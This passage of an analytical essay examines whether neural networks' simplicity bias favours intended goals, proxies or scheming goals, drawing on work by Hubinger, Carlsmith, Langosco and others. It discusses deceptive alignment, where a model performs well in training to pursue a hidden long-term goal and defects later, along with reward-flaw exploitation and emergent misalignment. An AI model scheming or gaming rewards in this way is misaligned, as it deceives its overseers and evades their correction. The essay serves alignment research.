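U, Σ and V come from W and pick out the directions in which it has the strongest effect. The P's are fixed random tables. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which many parts of the network can share. Each number scales a change to the network that is otherwise fixed before training.

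The main test used the older language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with 7,500 for training and others for testing. At 16 bits each, 13 trained numbers take up 208 bits.

| Trained numbers | Size of the change | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after training on worked solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 208 bits | 91% | 83% |
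| 120 | 1,920 bits | 95% | 84% |

Morris and colleagues explain the difference between the last two columns much as the essay does. A worked solution contains many incidental details, and the model cannot separate them from the details that matter, so it uses space on all of them. In reinforcement learning, only the features that correlate with success accumulate across attempts, and the rest tend to cancel out.

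With four attempts at each problem and three passes through the data, the scores could provide up to 90,000 bits, more than 400 times the 208 bits that 13 numbers can hold. The limit in this experiment was therefore the size of the change, not the amount of reward. This limit is the closest parallel in these studies to a genome's capacity, because training could not make any change that takes more than 208 bits to specify, however much reward it would earn.

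The improvement may be smaller than the table suggests. In another set of results in the same paper, the untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K and the model with 13 trained numbers scores 91.8%, so some of the 15-point gain may depend on how the researchers posed or scored the problems. Results on harder mathematics are more convincing. Across six sets of problems, including GSM8K, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers, compared with 55.2% when training could change all 7.6 billion weights.

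Thirteen parameters cannot contain the mathematics these problems require. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for example by making its answers longer. Qwen's pretraining data may also have included similar problems, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters for the same performance. Larger models needed fewer than smaller ones. All the experiments were on mathematics, so it is unclear whether training so few parameters could also change other abilities, or goals.

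If they are, even a very tight limit would let a large model adopt many goals it already represents, including proxies. The limit would mainly exclude goals that need a lot of new detail, such as the 15,000-bit proxy with its description of the raters' weaknesses. Researchers could test this by training a model on rewards with a known flaw, allowing 13, 1,000 or a million trained numbers, and checking whether the model exploits the flaw less when fewer numbers are trained.

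The result would probably depend on the flaw. Exploiting a long list of exceptions might take more than 208 bits, but exploiting a general preference for longer answers might take far fewer. If Morris and colleagues are right about how their model improved, 13 numbers are enough to make a model write longer answers.

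## How many bits a goal costs in a network that already models the world

Simplicity bias acts on the whole function that a network computes, and a goal need not be a separate part of that function. A robot that fetches slippers has to recognise objects, keep its balance and plan a route, as well as pursue a goal. Training could simplify its vision or balance without shortening its goal. Getting from "training favours simple functions" to "training favours simple goals" therefore requires assuming that the network contains something like a separate goal and that a shorter goal makes the whole function simpler.

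Gradient descent guarantees neither. It treats every weight alike, and no weight is labelled as belonging to vision, planning or values. Critics of Pope's argument have made this point. Training changes a network's weights more directly than evolution changed the brain, but it has no separate values module to adjust, and it keeps whatever small changes improve the results. The outcome may be a collection of habits, such as turning left at walls and gripping anything soft near a door. The robot's behaviour could be directed at slippers even though no part of the network specified slippers as the goal. Pressure towards simplicity would then reduce the number of habits, with no clear effect on the goal.

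### One behaviour, many possible goals

Even a complete description of an agent's behaviour does not settle how long its goal is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write an agent's behaviour as

π = p(R).

The reward function R scores every action in every situation. The planner p turns those scores into behaviour, including mistakes and biases, and π is the resulting policy. If an observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation and looks for the shortest planner and reward function that together produce this behaviour, some of the shortest pairs will be odd.

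| Planner | Reward function | Where most of the bits are |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest score | 1 for whatever the agent in fact does, 0 for anything else | In the reward function |
| Ignores the scores and always produces the agent's behaviour | 0 for everything | In the planner |
| Takes the action with the lowest score | −1 for whatever the agent in fact does, 0 for anything else | In the reward function |

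These pairs are short because each adds only a line or two to a description of the behaviour. No other pair that fits the behaviour can be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward function reproduces the behaviour. If the shortest description of the behaviour takes 10,000 bits, the goal takes about 10,000 bits in the first row and almost none in the second. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function also leaves the behaviour unchanged, so a robot that reliably brings the slippers might be a good planner that values bringing them or a perfectly bad planner that values losing them.

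Armstrong and Mindermann asked how a machine could infer human preferences, and they conclude that it needs assumptions that observation alone can't supply. Most people would assume that the robot is reasonably competent but sometimes makes mistakes. Competence rules out the second and third rows, and the possibility of mistakes rules out the first, where the robot always does exactly what it values most. These assumptions, rather than the preference for short descriptions, have then narrowed down the goal. Researchers studying a network can also inspect its weights, as well as its behaviour, to see how it arrives at its actions.

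Simplicity bias may favour a separate goal when the training situations vary a lot. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a reward function usually represents a task much more succinctly than a policy does. In an invented example, a robot that works in 1,000 houses might need 200 bits of habits for each, or 200,000 bits in total. A general planner might do the same job with 50,000 bits plus a short goal. In a single house, the habits would take only 200 bits, far fewer than the planner.

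### Spelling out a goal or pointing to it

Suppose that a network does have a separate goal. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk by the first author of the funnel argument, describes such a network as having three parts:

L(network) = L(world model) + L(search) + L(goal).

The world model is what the network has learned about how things are, and the search procedure finds actions that would achieve a goal. A capable network needs both whatever its goal is, so candidates differ mainly in the last term, L(goal | world model). This is the number of bits the goal needs when the world model supplies the rest, much as experience supplied the child's knowledge of figs. Hubinger doubts that real networks are this tidy, but the simplified picture makes it easier to compare goals.

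A network with a goal about slippers could store a complete description of them, separate from its other knowledge of slippers. Or it could store a pointer, a short specification that refers to a concept the network already represents. Using a pointer is like writing "see page 212" instead of copying out the page.

Spelling out a concept could take many bits. In *Scheming AIs*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2023) estimates an upper limit on this number for a model with a trillion weights. If at most 1% of the weights represent concepts as complex as honesty, and the model knows at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes at most about a million weights on average. At the 2 bits per weight mentioned earlier, that is at most about 2 million bits.

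Now suppose that the network represents a million concepts and that each has a number. Since

log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9,

a 20-bit number is enough to pick out any of them. The pointer to honesty takes 20 bits, and so does the pointer to doors, however much more complex honesty is. If the network had to spell its goals out, "go to the door" might be well over a million bits shorter than "be honest". With pointers of equal length, that difference disappears.

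This example assumes that the concept exists by the time the goal forms. Early humans could not have used a pointer to fitness because they lacked the concept, and a network may acquire a crude goal before it learns the concept its designers want it to pursue. The example also assumes that each concept sits in one place where other parts of the network can refer to it, but real networks may spread a concept over many weights that also serve other purposes. The machinery that reads the pointer and turns it into action takes bits too, though every goal would need the same machinery.

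Pointers may also differ in length. An efficient code gives shorter pointers to concepts it refers to more often, so a concept that accounts for one reference in eight takes 3 bits, and one that accounts for one in a billion takes about 30. Finally, the comparison matters only if simplicity bias responds to something like these bits. The experiments described earlier measured whole functions, so they don't show whether it does.

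### Short instructions for trained language models

Some measurements on language models do show that a short specification can have a large effect on a network that already knows a lot. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model's weights θ.

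As with Kolmogorov complexity, they need a substitute for the exact length, so they build short programs and treat the length of each as an upper bound. Some programs contain a compressed prompt with a few examples, some contain compressed training data on which the program first trains the model, and others contain a small set of extra weights.

The pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much information as 90 words of plain text, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Such programs rely on what the model has already learned. For the smaller Olmo3-7B, the best program of any length reached 67.6% with pretrained weights and 1.1% with random ones.

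Getting the best possible performance took a much longer program. Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits for its best score in mathematics and about 25 million for its best score in following instructions. After the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. This may be partly because the further training included the training data for both tasks.

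All these figures are for tasks, and a program that gets a model to solve problems need not change what the model pursues. The figures make it plausible that a few thousand bits can draw on knowledge that would take vastly more bits to write out. They also suggest that getting a behaviour roughly right can take far fewer bits than getting it exactly right, which may also be true of goals.

### The case that simplicity favours other goals

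Hubinger accepts that networks can use pointers but still expects simplicity to work against the intended goal. He assumes that the designers train the network very thoroughly. In the coin game, they would move the coin around until heading for the end of the level no longer earned reward, and they would similarly rule out every other proxy they could detect. A network that still scores perfectly must understand exactly what the designers want. Hubinger considers three kinds of network that fit this description.

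| What the network pursues | Why it does well in training | What its goal has to specify |
|---|---|---|
| The intended goal, spelled out | It pursues that goal directly | The whole intended goal |
| The intended goal, through a pointer | It looks up the goal in its world model and pursues it | A reference that picks out the right thing in every case |
| Some other long-term goal, such as having as many gold coins as possible over all time | It expects that doing well now will let it pursue its own goal later | Only that other goal |

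Hubinger calls the last case deceptive alignment, and Carlsmith calls it scheming. A schemer uses its world model to work out which behavior training rewards and then behaves that way, so its goal does not need to include that information. A more complex intended goal lengthens the first two descriptions but not the schemer's, so the schemer's is the shortest once the intended goal is complex enough. Training can also produce a schemer with any long-term goal, and some of these goals are presumably very simple.

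The argument depends on the pointer to the intended goal needing many bits, and Hubinger uses the example of a duckling to explain why it might. "Follow the first thing you see" is a very short pointer to the duckling's mother, but it picks out the wrong animal if a human is present at hatching. A correct pointer has to include more about what makes something a mother. Similarly, a pointer to what the designers want could refer to what a certain person says, the instructions on a certain computer or the wishes of the head of the company. These usually agree, but each is wrong in some cases, and thorough training would penalise every error until the pointer was right.

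A second version of the argument concerns the order in which a network learns things. Early in training, the network acquires crude goals, such as getting whatever its gold-coin detector responds to. Later, it may understand what training rewards more accurately than those goals reflect. Gradient descent could then correct the goals gradually, or it could extend a crude goal from the current game to the whole future, which might take only a small change. With a long-term goal, the network would have a reason to use everything it knows about training to score well. Its score would then no longer depend on which long-term goal it had, so training would do little to correct that goal.

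Hubinger does not know how large the schemer's advantage is. He thinks a modest change to training might overcome an advantage of 10 bits, but that one of 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training.

### The exception for prediction

The argument fails if the intended goal is itself very short. Predicting text, a language model's pretraining task, may be such a goal. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) again measures a goal's complexity by the length of its description given a good world model. Nearly all the difficulty of prediction lies in modelling the world, so by that measure the instruction to predict the next word adds almost no complexity. The goal of prediction may be about as short as the simplest long-term goal, in which case a schemer would have little or no advantage.

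"Satisfy human preferences" is different because, on their account, even a perfect world model leaves open how to calculate what people prefer from the physical facts. A pointer to human preferences would be shorter than a full description of them, but it might still need many bits to specify where they are in the world model.

A predictor also needs a specification of the data it is predicting. Hubinger and colleagues call this its camera. For example, the camera might be "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022". Many specifications fit the training text equally well but differ in new situations, so the network needs some bits to choose one. A schemer has to specify something similar, because it needs a way to tell how many gold coins there are. Hubinger and colleagues suggest collecting training data as simply as possible, to keep the predictor's specification short.

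The exception may not hold after later training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the network for text that people would rate highly. The network may still predict text, but now the text that a particular sort of helpful assistant would write. Describing that assistant could take more bits than describing a simple long-term goal, and the original argument would then apply again. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible, but uncertain, that the result would still be a predictor.

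Carlsmith is puzzled that predicting the next word should count as simpler than getting reward in the current episode. Both goals refer to something the network can represent, and neither is obviously harder to point to.

### Whether a few bits matter

A schemer needs concepts like honesty and reward, because it has to understand what training rewards in order to play along. Carlsmith therefore argues that a schemer can save only on the pointer, not on representing these concepts. He sees no reason why a pointer to a complex concept should be much longer than a pointer to a simple one. He compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of beauty in imperfect and impermanent things. Wabi-sabi may take far more weights to represent, but either may be equally easy to pursue for a network that already represents both.

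Pointers might still differ in length if the network stored its concepts in order of complexity. In Carlsmith's illustration, pleasure is at position 15 and wabi-sabi at position 125,355. The number 15 takes 4 bits to write and 125,355 takes 17, so the pointer to wabi-sabi is 13 bits longer, even though wabi-sabi takes 10,000 weights to represent and pleasure takes 23.

Carlsmith also gives a rough upper limit on how much simpler an alternative goal could be. If a network has 2⁵⁰ concepts (about a million billion), an efficient code for them needs at most 50 bits per concept on average. If the intended goal has a pointer of average length and each bit takes up one weight, the simplest alternative uses at most 50 fewer weights, or one part in 20 billion of a network with a trillion weights.

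How much this matters depends on why training favours simplicity. If it does so because a shorter goal frees weights for tasks that earn more reward, 50 weights in a trillion are almost certainly negligible. But if training favours simple functions directly, apart from any effect on reward, the share of capacity is the wrong measure. Under the rule from Mingard and colleagues' work, in which probability falls as 2^(−a·K), a difference of 13 bits makes the shorter goal 2¹³, or about 8,000, times more likely if a is 1, but only about 2.5 times more likely if a is 0.1. The rule is an upper bound that comes from small networks, so neither figure is a prediction, but they show that a difference of a few bits could have a large effect or hardly any.

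Evidence could easily outweigh a gap this size. By the earlier crossover formula, a goal that is 13 bits longer but saves 0.01 bits per example overtakes the shorter one after 1,300 examples. In Hubinger's scenario, though, no example distinguishes the two goals, because a schemer behaves perfectly throughout training. A small difference in length might then decide the outcome.

Carlsmith raises a more basic doubt about applying simplicity to goals. Preferring simple explanations helps a network model the world, perhaps because patterns in the world tend to be simple. But unless there are objective moral facts, there is no true goal for a network to discover, so the usual explanation of why simplicity helps doesn't carry over from beliefs to goals.

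This undermines the hope that the simplest goal will also be the right one, but it is a weaker argument against simplicity bias itself. If simple functions are common among random weight settings, or if weight decay keeps weights small, these effects apply to all the weights, including any that encode a goal. It is unknown whether they would apply as strongly to goals as to the rest of the network.

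A strong bias towards simple goals would also have an odd implication. Suppose the simplest long-term goal for a network with detailed knowledge of physics were to maximise the amount of hydrogen. If simplicity alone decided the network's goal, it might end up pursuing hydrogen even if it had been trained entirely on collecting gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this, and in most stories about schemers, their goals have some connection to their training. Training might make certain concepts easier to turn into goals because the network uses them so often, but the same would apply to the intended goal and the reward, which are among the things that matter most in training.

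Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for an advanced, goal-directed model that understands its own situation and was trained by standard methods. In reaching that figure, he gives the simplicity arguments little independent weight and relies more on the argument that many different goals would give a model a reason to scheme.

### The cost of extra reasoning

A schemer has to do some reasoning that other networks can skip. It has to work out that doing well in training will serve its own goal, then work out what doing well requires, and also watch for a chance to stop cooperating. A network that pursues the intended goal only has to work out what doing well requires.

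Hubinger agrees that this takes more computation but denies that it makes the network's description longer. He argues that a general search procedure can derive the extra steps each time the network runs, so the weights don't have to store them. By the same reasoning, training might not shorten a schemer by replacing its goal with reward. If the search procedure already derives the aim of getting reward from the schemer's goal, training would have to write reward into the weights as a new goal, which may be no shorter than the old one.

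Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning might need its own weights, especially in a network made up of tangled habits with no general search procedure. If recognising a safe opportunity to defect took a circuit of 1,000 weights at 2 bits each, the circuit would add 2,000 bits, far more than a saving of 13 bits on the pointer. It would also restrict weights that could otherwise vary freely, so fewer settings of the weights would produce a schemer. The same effect made "always 0" the most common function of the single neuron.

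The extra computation may put schemers at a disadvantage even if it adds nothing to the description. A network can do only so much computation in one pass, and whatever it uses to plan for the distant future is not available for the task. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage substantially outweighs what a schemer gains from having a simpler goal, though he is unsure that either matters much. Both may matter more early in training, when the network has fewer useful circuits and less reasoning ability to spare. He suggests that designers could increase the disadvantage, for instance by putting models under more time pressure.

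Hubinger is less hopeful about pressure for speed. In one translation experiment, the smallest networks that could fit the training data were the worst at translating new text. He takes this as a sign that networks selected to use little computation generalise badly, so developers competing on performance will avoid them. But the experiment varied network size, so it doesn't show that a mild penalty on long chains of reasoning would also make networks generalise worse.

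### When the intended goal is still expensive

A pointer to the intended goal takes few bits only if the network already has a concept that matches that goal. Designers often want something vaguer or more disputed than a concrete object such as slippers. A network trained on human writing might represent helpfulness as doing what the user asks, what the user will be glad of next year, or what a rater would mark highly. If it had 1,000 such variants, choosing one would take about 10 bits on top of the pointer to helpfulness in general.

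A network can easily store ten bits, but it also needs a source for them. Ten well-chosen examples could identify one variant out of 1,000 if each example ruled out half of the remaining variants, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If every training example fits all 1,000 variants, the examples provide none of the ten bits, as when the slippers were always by the front door.

For a contested idea such as fairness, the network may have no single concept that the designers would accept. It may represent what several groups of people call fair but have no rule for cases where the groups disagree. The designers would then need a definition built from many concepts. A definition that combined 250 concepts at 20 bits each would take 5,000 bits, plus the rules for combining them, while a proxy that used a single existing concept would take 20. With a gap that large, Hubinger's claim that the intended goal is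 comparatively long would hold even in a network that uses pointers.

Vague concepts also make a goal's description longer. A pointer to "harm" does not settle whether hurt feelings count, or a small risk to many people. Each ruling the designers want that the concept does not already imply takes more bits. A long list of rulings with no pattern would take almost as many bits as spelling out the goal.

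Proxies can be vague as well. Hubinger notes that "the reward" could mean the result of a formula, the contents of certain transistors or something else, and he thinks the reward would be complex to specify in terms of what a network usually represents. But designers need one or a few acceptable versions of the intended goal, while a proxy that goes wrong can take any form that fits the training data. If each extra bit halves a goal's probability, 1,000 variants of a proxy at 30 bits each are together about as likely as a single goal of 20 bits. The variants of a vague proxy can therefore have a combined advantage over the intended goal even if none of them takes fewer bits to specify.

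Carlsmith warns against relying on such counts, because training can select very strongly. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ bad goals for every good one. If each step of gradient descent could halve the number of remaining goals, 100 steps would be enough to overcome those odds, and a large training run may have more than a million. But if all the goals earn the same reward, training can favor the good one only through some other difference, such as the extra reasoning that a schemer needs.

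## Which goals trained systems pick up when several fit the training

When several goals earn the same reward in training, researchers can find out which one an agent has learned by testing it where the goals conflict. Langosco, Koch and colleagues published the first such experiments on deep reinforcement learning in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained one agent on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, the coin game described earlier, and then put the coins in random places. The agent generally ignored the coins but still avoided obstacles competently on its way to the end of the level.

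Langosco and colleagues suggest two reasons why a proxy might be easier to learn than the intended goal. It may use features that are simpler or that otherwise suit the network's inductive biases. It may also be denser, meaning the agent achieves it more often. Their experiments show that agents do learn proxies, but most of the experiments don't distinguish between these two reasons.

### Coins and cheese

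A forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, uses simplicity to explain the goal learned in CoinRun. Its authors guess that an agent picks the goal that takes the fewest parameters to encode, because such a goal takes up more of the space of possible weights. They expect "go to the end of the level" to take fewer parameters than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level". This comparison is a little unfair because the second goal contains the first. It would be fairer to compare the first goal with "go to the coin", and the number of parameters that goal takes depends on whether the network already recognises coins.

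The network could learn to pursue coins. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, agents missed it much less often in the test. With 100,000 levels, that is 2,000 levels where the proxy could fail. If each failure took 10 extra bits (an invented figure), the coin goal would save 20,000 bits. Its description could then be at most about 20,000 bits longer than the proxy's, by the earlier crossover formula. This bound is very loose because the formula describes an idealised learner, but the experimental result looks more like the effect of a penalty on complexity than of a fixed limit.

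Another agent learned to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. This proxy was much more persistent than the previous agent's. Langosco and colleagues trained further agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner, and the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. An agent that heads for the corner ends up near such cheese anyway, so it loses little reward by ignoring the cheese's exact position.

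CoinRun also raises a doubt about what "the goal" of a network is. The agent has a policy and a critic, which estimates how much reward is coming, and both use the same image-processing layers. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. The agent kept moving right, through the wall, all 114 times it got there, whereas it should have stopped at the wall or come back to it if the policy had the same proxy as the critic. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall, while the policy had learned to move right. Anyone measuring the description length of this agent's goal would have to choose between the two.

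### Keys, shields and trees

In a third game, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, and occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory.

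"Collect keys" and "open chests" each involve one kind of object and one action, so neither has an obviously shorter description. Langosco and colleagues think density may explain why the agent learned the proxy, collecting keys, over the intended goal, opening chests. The agent has to pick up a key before it can open a chest, so it achieves the proxy earlier and at least as often.

Shah and colleagues tested a similar case on a grid with apples, shields and monsters. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it, but a shield destroys the monster on contact. Agents trained in 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them. In 200-step test episodes, they kept collecting shields after destroying all the monsters. "Collect apples and shields" is shorter than "collect apples, and also shields while there are monsters", so a bias towards short goals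 would predict this. But the agents collected fewer shields and more apples than the shorter goal would imply, so their behaviour fell between the two goals. Agents trained in 100-step episodes saw enough monster-free situations to learn the intended goal.

Another of Shah and colleagues' agents is the clearest case of a simple goal being learned first. It earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing, so the best policy was to stop chopping when few were left. The agent learned continuously in 256 copies of the environment, with no resets or separate test. At first it moved at random, and there were usually 10 trees. As it got better at chopping, it cut down trees even when only one to three remained, and most of the copies lost all their trees. After a long period with almost no reward, the agent learned to leave small groups of trees alone. By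 the end it mostly chopped when at least seven were standing.

"Chop trees" is simpler than "chop trees if at least seven are left", and the agent learned them in that order. But a learner with no preference for simplicity might have gone through the same stages, because the agent's experience also changed. While it was bad at chopping, trees were never scarce, and any improvement in chopping earned more reward. It had no evidence in favour of restraint until it had destroyed most of the trees. In another version, trees did not grow back once they were gone. The agent drove them extinct and could not recover, however long it trained.

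A proxy can also be longer to state than the intended goal. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten example dialogues in which the model asks the user for the value of each unknown in an expression such as x + y − 3, then evaluates the expression. Every example had two unknowns. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none it asked needless questions such as "What's 6?". Its behaviour matched the rule "ask for each unknown, but always ask at least one question". This is the intended rule with an extra clause, and all ten examples fit both versions.

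Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training, a partner bot visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, even though its observations included the penalties it received. "Follow your partner" is a short pointer, much like the duckling's. It was also the easiest way to earn reward in training, because an agent that follows an expert does not have to explore. The experiment can't show how much each advantage contributed to what the agent learned.

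### Colour or shape

Langosco and colleagues tried to make a fairer comparison by giving an agent two visual cues to the same object. The goal in training was a yellow line in a random part of a maze. In the test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red line, so the agent had to choose between the colour and the shape of the original goal. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found an explanation other than colour being simpler than shape for a network. They first noticed that shrinking the image to the agent's 64 by 64 pixel input made lines invisible about half of the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. If the two kinds of invisibility are independent, an agent that had no preference and went to whichever object it could see would choose the gem about 65% of the time.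 That could account for only part of the 89%.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible and had pure colours. This cut training time from about 40 hours to 40 minutes, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. In each experiment the agents differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the choice of training levels. Most of the first 100 agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line.

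A change of colour should not make shape more important. It can appear to because the network receives an image as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together, so an agent can find a yellow line using either grid. In the green grid, a green line looks the same as the yellow line from training, while a yellow gem has the wrong shape. In the red grid, the gem shows up as a bright object but the green line does not. An agent can therefore seem to prefer shape or colour depending on which grid it learned to use.

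To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents on plain black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. Roughly equal numbers of agents favored each color, though many had no strong preference. Differences in this preference accounted for 56% of the variation across agents in how often they chose a yellow gem over a red line, and the rest remains unexplained. One agent preferred a green line to a red line, and a red line to a yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape after all.

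"Bright in the red grid" and "bright in the green grid" should have almost the same description length for a network. If the goals are equally simple, simplicity bias can't determine which one the network learns, which leaves the choice open to chance. The results are therefore consistent with simplicity bias, but they show that it can leave an important part of an agent's behaviour undetermined.

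Rarer outcomes are harder to interpret. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one both strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and remained highly capable. If each extra bit halved a goal's probability, a one-in-512 outcome would correspond to 9 extra bits relative to all the other outcomes as a group. But a rare combination of starting weights and training levels could produce the same outcome even if the goals were equally long.

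### Training on one goal after another

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how an agent's goals depend on its training history. Their agents navigated 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals. The researchers trained 12 agents on one goal each, then trained eight versions of each on a second goal, which produced another 96 agents. Including agents trained with a distracting object in the maze, they had a total of 298.

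They tested every agent in 276 environments, one for each pair of objects from a set of 24 that included new colours and shapes. Nothing in training determined what an agent should do when it saw, say, a green ring and a black diamond. Brown and Young nevertheless found that the choices were fairly consistent. They gave each object a score V for each agent, using the system that ranks chess players, in which

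P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

An object 200 points ahead of another should win about 76% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, they predicted the preferred object correctly 89.73% of the time. These agents therefore had something like stable preferences, which gives some support for treating a learned goal as a definite thing.

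On average, shape influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem. But this varied between particular shapes and colours. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black had the weakest effect of any colour, probably because the maze walls were also black.

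Brown and Young capture much of this with a small model. An object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, and training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed level, which we can call 1. Colour and shape share the increase unequally. If i is one of the goal's two features and j the other, the share that goes to i is

(Mᵢᵢ + Mᵢⱼ) / (Mᵢᵢ + Mⱼⱼ + 2Mᵢⱼ),

where Mᵢᵢ measures how readily the network learns to value feature i, and Mᵢⱼ measures how far training on one feature affects the other. Brown and Young estimate these numbers from the agents' choices. M is 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. Red therefore gets about a third of the value of a red cross but more than half the value of a red diamond.

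The next table applies their estimates to four training histories, assuming that all values start at zero and that each training stage continues until the current goal reaches a value of 1.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
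| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

In the third row, the agent already values red when it first meets a red cross, so it needs to learn less about crosses. Similarly, the real agents that trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than those that trained only on a red cross. Early preferences also persisted. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Nothing in the second stage trained those preferences away, because the mazes in that stage contained only the new goal.

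Because of persistence, the goal an agent ends up with may not be the simplest one that fits its latest training, but it could still be the simplest one that fits all of its training. One variant of Brown and Young's model treats the two stages as if they had happened together. Its prediction error was 0.153, against 0.151 for the full model, 0.204 for a variant that considered only the last stage, and 0.368 for random guesses. What an agent had trained on mattered much more than the order. The main exception was when the two goals shared a colour or shape, as in the last two rows of the table.

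Brown and Young used one type of network and one random seed per agent. The results with the yellow line suggest that another seed could change an individual agent's preferences, so the averages over many agents are more reliable than the result from any single agent.

### Simplicity and its rivals

Agents followed colour over shape in Langosco and colleagues' maze, but usually followed shape over colour in Brown and Young's. This reversal would be hard to explain if goals had a fixed ranking by simplicity, because either "go to objects of this colour" or "go to objects of this shape" would then be the simpler goal in both mazes.

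A supporter of simplicity bias could reply that each network has its own code, so colour might be simpler for one network and shape for the other. The two experiments used different network designs, image sizes and objects, and earlier sections give good reasons to think this explanation possible. But it makes the theory hard to test. Unless someone measures the length of each goal in the network's code beforehand, a supporter can explain any preference by saying that the winning goal must have been simpler for that network.

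Other properties of a goal can have the same effect as simplicity, and experiments could vary them separately.

| Property | Meaning | A way to vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | How few bits the goal takes, given what the network already represents | Add exceptions, such as "red objects, except in the left half of the maze" |
| Salience | How strongly the network responds to the cue | Make the object larger or brighter |
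| Density | How often the agent achieves the goal in training | Change the number of keys in each level |
| Training order | Which goal the agent learned first | Swap the stages of training |

The separation is not perfect, because a brighter object may also be simpler for a network to detect, and an agent that reaches a goal more often learns it sooner. Still, most of the experiments so far seem to concern properties other than simplicity. Brown and Young interpret their estimates as learning rates for each feature, which makes them closest to salience. Their estimate for a cross is two and a half times higher than for a diamond, though a cross is not obviously simpler. A comment on the forum post suggests that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more than which final state is simplest.

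### Broad misalignment from narrow training

Language models can also generalise in more than one way from the same training. Turner, Soligo and colleagues describe in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* how fine-tuning (further training) a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it misaligned much more broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. Experts surveyed before the result was published had not expected it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%.

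Suppose a model trains only on bad medical advice. It could learn to give harmful answers about medicine, or it could learn to give harmful answers about everything. Both fit the training data. If pointers take 20 bits each, as in the earlier illustration, the broad disposition needs a pointer to harm, while the narrow one also needs a pointer to medicine and a rule for combining them. The narrow disposition would then be more than 20 bits longer, and simplicity bias would favour the broad one. (The broad disposition is a proxy only in a loose sense, because nobody wants the model to give bad medical advice either.)

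*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda that seems to fit this explanation. They argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment limited to one task. But a disposition can be easy to induce without having a short description of its own. Pretraining exposes a model to an enormous amount of human writing, including lies, threats and the words of fictional villains. The model may already be able to produce many kinds of harmful answers, so that fine-tuning only has to make them more likely. In the notation used earlier, L(broad disposition | pretrained model) could be small even if L(broad disposition) is very large.

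These explanations are compatible, because pretraining could make a pointer to harm possible, but they have different implications for other systems. If broad harmfulness is simple in itself, many kinds of network should be prone to it. If pretraining makes it simple, changing the pretraining data could make it less simple.

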